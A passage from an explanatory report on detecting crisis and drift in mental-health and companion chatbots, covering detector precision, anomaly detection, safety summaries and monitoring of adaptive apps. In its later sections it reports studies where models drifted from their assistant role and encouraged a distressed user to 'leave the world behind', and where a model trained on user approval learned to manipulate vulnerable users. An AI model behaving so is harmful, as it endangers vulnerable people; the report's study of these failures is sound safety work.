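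A second detector can help greatly. For example, a screener with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate examines every message and passes those it flags to a stricter checker with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The system acts only if both flag the message.

| Detector, on 100,000 messages | Risky messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 95 | 999 | 9% |
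| Screener alone | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Screener, then checker | 93 | 100 | 48% |

The checker does better than the single detector mainly because a larger share of the messages it receives is risky, about 1 in 50 after screening compared with 1 in 1,000 before. The tradeoff is slightly lower recall, at 93%.

These figures assume that the two detectors make independent errors, meaning that the checker is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message that the screener wrongly flagged than any other harmless message. This is often false, because some harmless messages, such as "This deadline is killing me" or a murder scene from a novel, are harder for any detector to classify than a request for a recipe. The two detectors may also share training data or come from the same language model. If the checker wrongly flags 20% of the harmless messages that the screener sends it, instead of 2%,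 the system raises 999 false alarms and its precision falls back to about 9%.

Developers should therefore test the checker on messages that the screener has flagged, not on ordinary traffic. They can also make the two systems' errors less alike by giving the checker information the screener lacked, such as the earlier conversation or the user's answer to a direct question. Even a good checker's flags still need human review. *Beyond Simulations* reports that a checker in the mental-health app Ash flagged all six confirmed cases in a sample and under 1% of the harmless ones, but only six of its eleven flags were correct.

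### How common signs of crisis are

The 1-in-1,000 example is optimistic for a general-purpose chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT messages and weekly users showed each of three kinds of concern. The table applies the detectors above to the message estimates, again assuming independent errors.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | Precision, single detector | Precision, screener and checker |
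|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5% | 32% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

Of the two figures for suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people twice.

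A developer setting a threshold should use the message rate for a detector that reads every message, and the user rate, which is several times higher, for one that assesses a user's whole week. The weekly assessment may come too late, though. A mental-health app will probably have higher rates than ChatGPT because of the people it attracts, so its developer should measure them rather than use OpenAI's.

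OpenAI's estimates depend on imperfect detection. If its method wrongly counted 0.05% of harmless messages as suicidal, those errors alone would equal its published estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. Its figures count signs in conversations, so they don't measure how many users went on to harm themselves.

Anthropic has estimated how often a conversation could distort the user's judgement. The Decoder gives the example of a chatbot that confirms, without asking any questions, that a user's partner is manipulative. Anthropic found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and for distorting their actions in about 1 in 6,000. These rates are useful for planning checks on a chatbot's replies, but they don't update OpenAI's figures on people in crisis, which measure something different.

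The wording of a survey's questions can also inflate a rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select conversations. A company that estimates its base rate without either precaution could conclude that crises are common and greatly overestimate its detector's precision.

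### Combining signals

Yu and colleagues describe three ways to combine text, voice, face and body signals. Feature-level fusion merges the measurements before classifying them. The classifier can learn that a raised voice and sweating together mean more than either alone, but a missing sensor can disrupt it. Decision-level fusion uses a separate classifier for each signal and combines their outputs by voting or averaging. It handles a missing sensor better but may miss patterns that span several signals. Hybrid fusion combines signals partway through a neural network, sometimes with separate classifiers as a backup.

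Averaging scores from different classifiers may be reasonable for emotion but is dangerous for risk. Suppose a user calmly says that they intend to die. A text classifier might put the risk at 0.9 while the voice and face classifiers each put it at 0.1. The average is 0.37, which would fall below a threshold of 0.5. Taking the highest score would keep the estimate at 0.9, above the threshold.

However, false alarms from every signal add up. If the screener and checker above ran side by side, either could raise the alarm, and their errors were independent, recall would be 99.9%. But the system would also flag 6.9% of harmless messages, and if 1 message in 1,000 were risky, its precision would be 1.4%. If the checker instead missed every risky message that the screener missed, recall would stay at 98%.

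### Anian and the highest-risk rule

Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, present Anian, a prototype that uses this highest-risk rule. It is intended for Chinese-speaking users around pregnancy and birth, and selects mindfulness exercises or other support. The user types or speaks. For speech, an outside service returns a transcript, information about tone and its own safety signal. Anian then describes the user's state in four layers:

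| Layer | What it estimates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Expressed emotion | Sadness, anxiety, guilt, relief |
| L2 | Themes that call for support | Sleep problems, self-blame, isolation |
| L3 | Safety risk | None, low, moderate, high |
| L4 | The next step | Breathing exercise, prompt to seek support, safety escalation |

The safety rules in L3 run before the other layers. For a user who lies awake worrying, Anian might assign the labels "anxiety" and "sleep problems", find no safety risk, and offer a short sleep exercise. It rates the risk as moderate if a user says they may lose control, and high if they say they fear hurting the baby. Anian compares its rating of the text with the speech service's signal and keeps the higher one. If the result is moderate or high, it blocks the language model's ordinary reply and the ordinary synthetic voice, and the user gets fixed safety text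 and a prompt to seek human help.

Keeping L1 separate from L3 prevents the system from confusing emotion with risk. Sadness alone never triggers an escalation, and a calm voice can't override a suicidal statement. But L3 still has to judge risk from words. A new mother who says she dreads hurting her baby may be describing a frightening, unwanted thought rather than an intention, but both would get the same fixed response.

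To limit false alarms, L3 has filters for exaggeration, negated statements, quotations, talk about other people, and business idioms. Wang and colleagues consider these especially important in Chinese, where many harmless expressions contain high-risk words. But a crude filter could mark "I told my husband I don't want to die, but I was lying" as safe because it contains a negated statement. When the user is typing, the highest-risk rule can't correct that mistake, because the filter lowers the text rating before the comparison and there is no voice signal to override it.

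Anian's emotion layer has an F1 of 0.96 pooled over all labels but a macro-F1 of only 0.68, so it does much worse on some emotions than on others. Many of the labels came from Anian's own rules or from automatic tools, so high scores partly show that the models learned to reproduce their output. The roughly 858,000 records came from public collections such as social media posts and everyday dialogues, not from interviews with perinatal patients.

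L3 made no mistakes on 233 constructed safety cases, catching every high-risk statement and dismissing every harmless idiom. This is a sensible engineering test because a failure would have revealed a fault in the rules. But the team chose the cases in advance, and real users will express themselves in ways they did not anticipate.

The sample is also too small to rule out a serious error rate. Even if all 233 messages had been harmless and drawn at random from real use, with no false alarms among them, the true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.3%. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% for suicidal messages, only about 4% of flagged messages would then be suicidal, even if the system caught every suicidal message. Wang and colleagues state that the result does not establish zero misses in real use. They have not yet tested how much the voice signal adds, or how the system copes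 with crying, background noise and regional accents.

### When a signal is unknown

Anian ranks its safety levels, from highest to lowest, as high, moderate, low, none and unknown. Wang and colleagues want to prevent an unavailable voice signal from lowering the rating of a dangerous text. Taking the higher of the text and voice ratings already prevents this, as long as unknown ranks below high. Ranking unknown below none also lets the language model reply as usual when the text rating is none and the voice signal is unknown. Anian allows an ordinary reply even when both are unknown.

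Ranking a missing voice signal below moderate works when the user is typing, because there is no voice to analyse and treating unknown as moderate would block every typed conversation. It works badly when the user speaks and the analysis fails. Suppose a user is crying, and the speech service drops the one phrase that reveals a suicidal thought and also fails to return a safety signal. Anian's rules find nothing in the damaged transcript, the missing signal ranks below moderate, and the user gets a breathing exercise. The highest-risk rule depends on the transcript or the voice signal to make up for a failure in the other, but one service supplies both, so they can easily fail together.

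A developer could fix much of this by replacing "unknown" with two values. "Not applicable" would mean that the user typed, and it would have no effect. "Failed" would mean that the user spoke but the speech service returned no safety signal or a low-confidence transcript. In that case, Anian could hold back the ordinary reply, say that it had trouble hearing, ask the user to repeat or type the message, and show where to find human help. The extra request would annoy some people on bad phone lines. Users whose accents the speech service handles poorly would also get it more often, so the developer would need to track how often each group does.

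## Detecting anomalies in the user, the conversation and the system

An anomaly is a departure from an expected pattern, such as Anian's voice signal failing, a user suddenly starting to write at four in the morning, or a chatbot beginning to promise eternal friendship. Developers can build an anomaly detector from a description of what is normal, without examples of each danger. The detector can therefore pick up problems that nobody foresaw, but it can't determine whether a departure is dangerous.

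### Single-point, contextual and gradual anomalies

A single-point anomaly is one reading that is extreme by itself, such as a distress rating of 9 out of 10 from someone who normally enters 2 or 3. A contextual anomaly is a reading that would be ordinary in other circumstances, such as a cheerful message sent an hour after the user described a parent's death. A gradual anomaly builds up from readings that each look normal, as when someone's messages become slightly more hopeless every week for two months.

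To find a single-point anomaly, software can standardise each reading by subtracting the user's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings usually vary. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the result is above 3.

In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) build context into the same calculation by keeping separate averages for different kinds of day. Suppose a user's distress averages 40 out of 100 on ordinary days and 55 on days with an argument or other bad event, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A reading of 60 is 2 standard deviations above average on an ordinary day, but only half a standard deviation above on a bad one.

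The researchers tested this on more than 100 million simulated series of daily mood ratings. Using separate averages for weekends and for days with bad events brought the first correct warning of depression forward by an average of up to 16 readings. The gain was largest when events affected mood strongly, and it depended on identifying the events correctly. False alarms came sooner when the researchers mislabelled 10–30% of the days. A chatbot that guesses from a conversation whether someone has had a bad day would probably make many such mistakes.

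Schreuder and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings of a man who relapsed into depression about four months into a study, while coming off antidepressants. For most of the 12 mental states he rated, the methods gave warnings at about the same time. When context was accounted for, the warning for suspicion came 25 days earlier and loneliness triggered a warning it otherwise had not, but both warnings were short-lived.

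Context can also hide a problem, because a death in the family can explain a user's distress even when the user is at risk. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* treats bereavement as a reason to watch more closely. Its example is a participant with depression and a history of amphetamine abuse, whose grandmother died on day 45 of monitoring. It tested whether software could detect a rise in low mood and craving after such events. A companion app could allow for more sadness on the day of a funeral and still raise an alarm if the sadness keeps growing for weeks.

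### Personal and population baselines

The baseline can come from the user's own past or from other people. A population baseline works from the first message, but it flags people who are merely unusual and misses a normally cheerful person whose mood has dropped to the average. A personal baseline avoids both mistakes once the system has enough data.

Evidence from bipolar disorder is less encouraging than that reasoning suggests. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) used 10,213 days of phone location data from 28 people, covering 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic (milder) episodes. They compared how many places each person visited, and how long they stayed, with that person's own baseline. No single measure had a recall above 70% with a false positive rate below 30%. They also describe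 earlier work on the same dataset, in which personal limits did no better than standard clinical cutoffs, and people's own mood ratings detected current episodes better than phone sensors did. Asking users how they feel may therefore help more than refining the baseline.

A new user has no personal baseline. People tend to report stronger negative feelings when they first start rating themselves, an effect called initial elevation bias, so a baseline from the first weeks may be too high for those feelings. The length of the baseline can also affect how often a system raises alarms. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* tested baselines of 4 to 12 weeks in a local disease-surveillance system. The 12-week baseline produced frequent alarms, while the 4-week baseline produced hardly any.

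One compromise is to start from the population average and give the user's own readings more weight as they accumulate. After n days, the baseline could be

(n × user's average + 14 × population average) ÷ (n + 14).

If the user averages 60 and the population 40, the baseline is 41 after one day, 50 after two weeks and 57 after ten weeks. These figures give the population average the same weight as 14 days of the user's data. The 14 is arbitrary, and a larger number would make the system adapt more slowly.

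*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that learns when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. The app made only 140 decisions per participant, so the researchers had it learn a single policy from everyone's data, although they expected participants to respond differently from one another.

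Like a baseline for body signals, this one will include any distress the user had at the start, so the software raises an alarm only if that distress gets worse. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* acknowledges a similar problem. Its participants were already coming off antidepressants during the baseline period, so if their restlessness was already rising, the detector would have been less sensitive to later increases.

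A developer can reduce this problem by combining the personal baseline, which detects change, with a fixed limit, which detects distress that has been high from the start. The fixed limit can be based on the population or a clinical cutoff. Exceeding it should prompt a conversation about continuing support rather than a warning each time, because people with chronic distress would otherwise get one every day.

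### A cumulative-sum detector

Detecting a gradual anomaly requires adding up weak evidence. E. S. Page introduced a method for this in 1954, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives its standard form. With standardised distress z(t) at reading t, a running total S that starts at 0, and a typical setting of 0.5, the rule is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5), with an alarm when S(t) is above 5.

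Subtracting 0.5 each time makes the total drift down while the readings are normal. Never letting it fall below zero prevents a good month from building up credit that would hide a later decline. Six readings are enough to show how it works:

| Reading | Standardised distress | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
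| 3 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 + 2 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.0 + 2 − 0.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

None of the six readings is extreme alone, so the single-point rule, with its limit of 3, would have missed them all. Schreuder and colleagues use a related detector, a moving average that gives recent readings more weight. With their settings, it would also raise the alarm at the sixth reading.

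The subtracted number should be half the size of the change the developer wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting rise of one standard deviation. No detector with the same false alarm rate finds a rise of that size faster on average. By a formula that Bourazas gives, detection with a threshold of 5 takes about ten readings, and false alarms occur roughly once every 940 readings. A user with daily readings would have a false alarm about every two and a half years, and an app with 100,000 such users would have about a hundred a day.

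These figures apply when each reading is independent of the last, but a bad mood often carries over to the next day. In Bourazas's example, a detector designed for one false alarm every 200 readings produces one every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and add up only the differences between the predicted and actual readings.

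The detector also raises alarms when readings swing more widely without rising on average. Mood swings may deserve attention, but telling the user that their distress has been rising would be wrong in this case.

### Unfamiliar inputs and when to abstain

An emotion classifier trained on adults' everyday messages has little basis for judging teenage slang, a poem or a voice distorted by crying. Distance-based detection can reveal such cases. It represents each input as a list of numbers, measures how far it lies from the training examples, and flags it as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. A threshold that lets through 99% of ordinary inputs also flags the other 1%.

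With body signals, the distance has to allow for measurements that normally rise and fall together. For two standardised signals x and y with correlation r, the Mahalanobis distance is

√[(x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)].

Suppose heart rate and movement have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 2 standard deviations above normal, as when someone is jogging, the Mahalanobis distance from normal is 2.1. If heart rate is 2 above normal but movement is 1 below, the distance is 4.8. Neither signal is extreme on its own in the second case, but the distance is larger because a high heart rate is unusual in someone who is sitting still.

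Software can represent the meaning of a text passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings and is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. *SPASM* (2026) uses it to check whether a simulated character stays consistent. Researchers question the character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it, then calculate the distance between the earlier and later answers. A safety layer could compare a user's message with its training examples in the same way.

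A message's distance from the training examples is a poor measure of danger. A harmless message in Korean may be far from examples written in English. A user who is not fine may still write "I'm fine, really", which is close to thousands of harmless messages.

A system should abstain from acting on an emotion estimate when the input is unfamiliar, a necessary sensor has failed, or signals contradict each other in a way it can't resolve. A tutor can then continue with the planned exercise, an exposure therapy program can keep the spider still, and a chatbot can ask what the user meant. The separate check for explicit risk should always keep running while the system abstains.

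### High energy in SLIP and ETHICS

Absorbed creative work and the start of a manic episode can look alike because both can involve excitement, fast ideas and big plans. *SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes a Korean diary app's safety layer, which follows the principle "do not pathologize high energy". An app that questioned every burst of enthusiasm would annoy many healthy users.

SLIP chooses the response. A language model scores each diary entry from 1 to 5 for emotional intensity and for the drive of the narrative. If both scores are at the minimum, the app shows crisis resources, because Kim considers numbness combined with a collapse of activity relatively unambiguous. If both are at least 4.5, the app prepares only a gentle check-in, such as asking whether the user is sleeping well. A second model can cancel the check-in if it finds a healthy explanation. ETHICS adds tags such as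 "isolation" or "hopelessness", which can raise the level of response but not lower it.

In about ten weeks of use, the app analysed 68 entries from 10 users. Five reached the high-energy threshold, and the second model classified all five as healthy absorption. Another entry set off a false child-abuse alert because the Korean for "according to one's philosophy" (철학대로) contains the word for abuse (학대). Further checks cancelled the alert because the entry was happy.

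The users were mostly diary enthusiasts rather than patients, so Kim also tested 91 AI-generated entries by five invented characters. One character spent eight days in an elevated state, sleeping two to four hours a night without feeling tired, spending more than $1,500 on impulse and stopping medication. The app did not respond on any of the eight days. After a night of two hours' sleep and a $500 purchase, it added the tag "flow-state".

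The app appears to have missed the episode mainly because its two scores did not capture sleep, spending or medication. The intensity score never rose above 4.0, so the high-energy rule never applied and the second model could not have excused the behaviour. This is a simpler explanation than Kim's, which presents the failure as a conflict between the principle and safety.

Kim then added three tags, for high energy despite little sleep, for grandiosity and for impulsive spending, and tried three models on the same entries:

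| Model | Elevated days detected (of 8) | False alarms on healthy high-energy days (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |

Stronger models clearly helped, but the samples are too small for precise comparisons. The eight days belong to one invented episode, and the two better models differ by one day. Even with no false alarms in ten entries, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as a quarter. GPT-5 also took 75 seconds and cost 4.5 cents per entry, compared with 3 seconds and 0.2 cents for the cheapest option. That is acceptable for a diary that the app analyses after the user finishes writing, but too slow for a live conversation.

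A personal baseline for sleep might catch the same episode with little computation. If someone usually sleeps seven hours with a standard deviation of one hour, a three-hour night is four standard deviations short. The cumulative-sum detector, applied to lost sleep, would reach 3.5 after one such night and cross the threshold after two, at 7. New parents and students before an exam would set it off too, so the first response should be to ask the user what is happening.

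OpenAI has described a similar weakness in ChatGPT. In its August 2025 example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it in a curious tone. OpenAI was preparing an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

Kim's system had the opposite problem with long-standing distress. The app proposed a gentle check-in for 81% of the 31 entries by a character with a history of trauma. A separate rule should have triggered a crisis response after three flagged days in a row, but only one entry received such a response. If the entries were daily, runs of three flagged days were unavoidable, so the rule was either inactive or did not work as described.

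Dangerous messages can also be too ordinary to stand out. Every layer missed a message in which the same character wished that the next morning wouldn't come.

### Long conversations and safety summaries

OpenAI says its safeguards weaken in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI did not publish a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem begins, so other developers can't use its account to set a safe message limit.

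A classifier outside the model can help because it can apply the same check to message 300 as to message 3. It still needs the earlier messages as context, and it can make mistakes. OpenAI said ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier underestimated the content's severity.

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that carry context between conversations, along with changes to its training and policies. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental-health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long the chatbot should consider it. In a later chat, a summary can lead the chatbot to withhold dangerous details and encourage the user to seek help.

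OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations:

| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses or from 60% to 90%. The tests also concentrated on hard cases, so the gains do not apply to all conversations about distress. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

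The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Factual errors matter because they can affect later chats. If a summary attributes a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user, the chatbot may respond to that user with needless caution from then on.

Even an accurate summary reduces privacy somewhat. People may open a new chat expecting a fresh start, or share an account with a relative, while the system still holds a sensitive note about an earlier conversation. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how long the company keeps the notes or describe a way for users to read and correct them. OpenAI does not use the notes for general personalisation, which limits the loss of privacy.

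A cumulative-sum detector would need to store only a running total and a baseline. Those numbers reveal little if they leak. They may be enough to trigger an alarm about rising distress, but they don't record what the user disclosed, and the chatbot needs some record of the words to interpret an ambiguous request.

### Lost data and drifting policies

A program that learns while people use it can develop faults after launch. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) calls monitoring essential for such programs. Some of the best-documented monitoring comes from trials of two apps that learn when to send health prompts. The Oralytics trial lasted 70 days for each of 79 people at risk of dental disease, and the MiWaves trial lasted 30 days for each of 122 young adults trying to cut down on cannabis. Neither app was designed to read emotions, though MiWaves' prompts included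 ways to reduce negative feelings.

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, argue that developers must protect both the participants and the scientific value of the data. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, sort possible faults by urgency and prepare fallbacks for them:

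| Level | What the fault affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The participant's experience or the usefulness of the data | Far too many prompts in a week |
| Yellow | The program's ability to learn or personalise | Missing information about the participant |
| Green | Later analysis, unless someone records the fault | A crash that changed some decisions |

Red and yellow faults trigger an automatic email to the developers. A good fallback can turn a red fault into a yellow one. Each morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and made it available to the participant's phone. The learning program crashed twice, and the app used the last saved schedule. The program also lost its connection to its database three times, and then it made a new random schedule with a 50% chance of a prompt at each possible time.

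Many of the faults began outside the learning program. As more people joined Oralytics, it made too many data requests and started getting empty replies. A server also timed out too soon and sent blank schedules to some phones. Staff discovered this when they saw that few participants had any prompts. MiWaves lost data when a participant crossed time zones and missed a check-in. It also ran out of memory twice, so the team added an automatic warning, which later went off once. Even with monitoring, an engineering error made the data from 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants unusable.

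The most worrying fault for a mental-health app occurred on the first day of the MiWaves trial. The trial team removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the learning program, which then assigned one person's treatment to another. Trella and colleagues rated the fault yellow, and the developers fixed it within a day. That rating was reasonable because the program only chose whether to send a prompt. In an exposure program, the same mix-up could give a frightened beginner the session meant for someone near the end of treatment, so it should be rated red there.

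Random choice is a suitable fallback only when every option is harmless. For example, an exposure therapy program for fear of spiders should hold the spider still rather than choose at random whether to bring it closer.

A learned policy can drift even when all the software is running. Each update changes how likely the program is to choose an action, and bad data can push those probabilities in the wrong direction. Both trials kept the probabilities within set limits and excluded corrupted data from updates. If an update failed, MiWaves kept using its last working policy. Staff or software also checked whether anyone got too many or too few prompts, and found no such case in either trial. A developer could run the cumulative-sum detector on the number of prompts per week to find a slow change that stays within the limits.

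These checks find numerical errors more easily than harmful patterns of behavior. Suppose a companion app learns that lonely users reply most often to messages sent at midnight. It could send more midnight messages without exceeding any weekly limit and still pass every technical check. To catch this, monitoring would have to track when messages go out and to whom, although a policy that plans ahead for users' growing reliance might not learn this behavior.

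### A model sliding out of its assistant role

A chatbot can also drift without further learning. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, traced some of this drift inside three openly available language models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in its normal assistant role and while playing up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it produces its words. They defined the assistant axis as the direction given by the difference between the assistant's average and the average over the other roles. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual role.

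The researchers then ran 100 simulated conversations per topic, each with up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like talk and discussions about AI consciousness. In one conversation, as a distressed user withdrew from everyone else, the model promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, the model encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

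The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A vulnerable disclosure can therefore pull the model away from its role early in a conversation, and a practical question can bring it back. A limit on conversation length would miss these early shifts. Long emotional conversations are still a particular concern because they can contain many vulnerable disclosures in a row.

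Distance from the assistant role is an anomaly, but it doesn't prove harm. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.39 to 0.52, between a reply's distance from that role and the rate of harmful answers to the next question. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant role as one playing a demon, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

As a remedy, the researchers tried activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. For activations h, an axis direction v of length 1 and a minimum τ, the rule is

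new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h·v is the current position. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 7, the rule adds 3 along the axis. If the position is 12, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the assistant's typical position and applied the rule in several layers of the network at once. When they replayed the two conversations with capping, the models still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. The model that had endorsed leaving the world behind now recognised signs of serious distress.

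Capping left performance roughly unchanged on four benchmarks, including one for emotional intelligence, but the only evidence that it helps distressed users is a few replayed examples with simulated people. The models were not among the most capable of their time, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond. They suggest that developers could also use the axis to measure drift as it happens. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it would have to look for drift in the replies.

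*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) did this for a voice assistant for older adults and found a different pattern. In 160 of 449 sessions, at least one reply drifted from the assistant's intended role. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth to 38% at its peak. In sessions on social wellness, which one might expect to be more emotional, it never exceeded 11%.

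Both results can be right, because Lu and colleagues measured distance from a general assistant role inside the model, while the voice study labelled visible departures from a session's purpose. An assistant that moves from an exercise check-in into medical advice may still be close to the general assistant role. Developers should therefore define drift for their own product and measure it separately for each type of conversation, including those that seem emotionally neutral.

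## Restricting the actions an adaptive system may choose

Monitoring can reveal a harmful behavior only after a system has developed it, but developers can also limit in advance what the system may do. Such limits matter most for a system that learns its policy from users' reactions, because it may learn to increase its reward in ways nobody intended.

### How rewarding engagement can deepen reliance

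A learned policy gives the probability of each available action in each state, where the state is what the system knows about the user and the conversation. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, estimated the policies of three chatbots from about 47,000 turns of conversation. They sorted users' messages into five states, including two kinds of distress, and the replies into seven kinds of action. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical support such as advice. Over four weeks of conversations with 110 participants, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. These estimates describe how the chatbots behaved, but transcripts can't reveal what the companies trained their models to maximise.

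An adaptive system's reward is a number that scores the result of each action. During training, the system adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. Suppose a companion app's reward is the number of messages a user sends, and a lonely user writes to it. If the app suggests phoning a friend, the user sends 8 messages that week. If the app says it will always be there, the user sends 10. The second reply gains only 2 messages that week, but suppose it also raises the chance of emotional reliance by 10 percentage points, and a reliant user sends 20 extra messages a week for 20 weeks. That adds an average of 0.1 × 20 × 20 = 40 messages. With this reward, planning further ahead strengthens the incentive to foster reliance.

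Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of learning by training a small language model on approval from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as using drugs. The model behaved well at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users and still gave the others sound advice. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it happens in commercial products.

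The evidence from real people is about the style of the replies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that sought or avoided a personal relationship to different degrees. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, they rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging. Those who used these versions also reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and 3 points more reliance, and their emotional and social health was no better.

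The relationship-seeking style's advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while attachment persisted. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy that style later on. Attachment was strongest when the style was moderately intense, so a rule against only the most effusive replies would still allow those that produce the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on engagement, but their results suggest what behaviour such training would produce.

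Weaker evidence points the same way. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey with a follow-up of 439 people, found that those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so later. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) draws on users' accounts to argue that attachment is a predictable result of designing for warmth and continued engagement, and that companies should not dismiss it as misuse.

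However, chatbots don't always become a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days. Four weeks later, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot, and 40 said they had kept playing the games. A dull chatbot may not be habit-forming, but a company that rewards engagement would keep changing it until people came back.

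### Maximising reward within a limit on harm

One remedy is to choose a better reward, such as whether a user still finds the help worthwhile a month later. Such measures arrive late and cover few users, so developers often keep an imperfect reward and add a limit on harm. In a constrained decision problem, the policy has to

maximise E[r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + …] while keeping E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ d.

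Here r(t) is the reward at turn t, c(t) is the cost at that turn, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and d is the limit on total cost over T turns. If the cost is 1 when a user first reaches a harmful state and 0 otherwise, the average total cost is the probability of harm.

For example, suppose a companion app can choose between two replies each turn. Reply A is warm, with a usefulness of 1 and a 6% risk per turn of pushing the user into harmful reliance. Reply B is friendly but encourages contact with other people, with a usefulness of 0.6 and a risk of 0.5% per turn. The developer will accept a total risk of 10% over eight turns. These figures are invented, and a real developer should want a much lower limit. Over the eight turns, always choosing A would harm 39% of users, compared with 3.9% for B.

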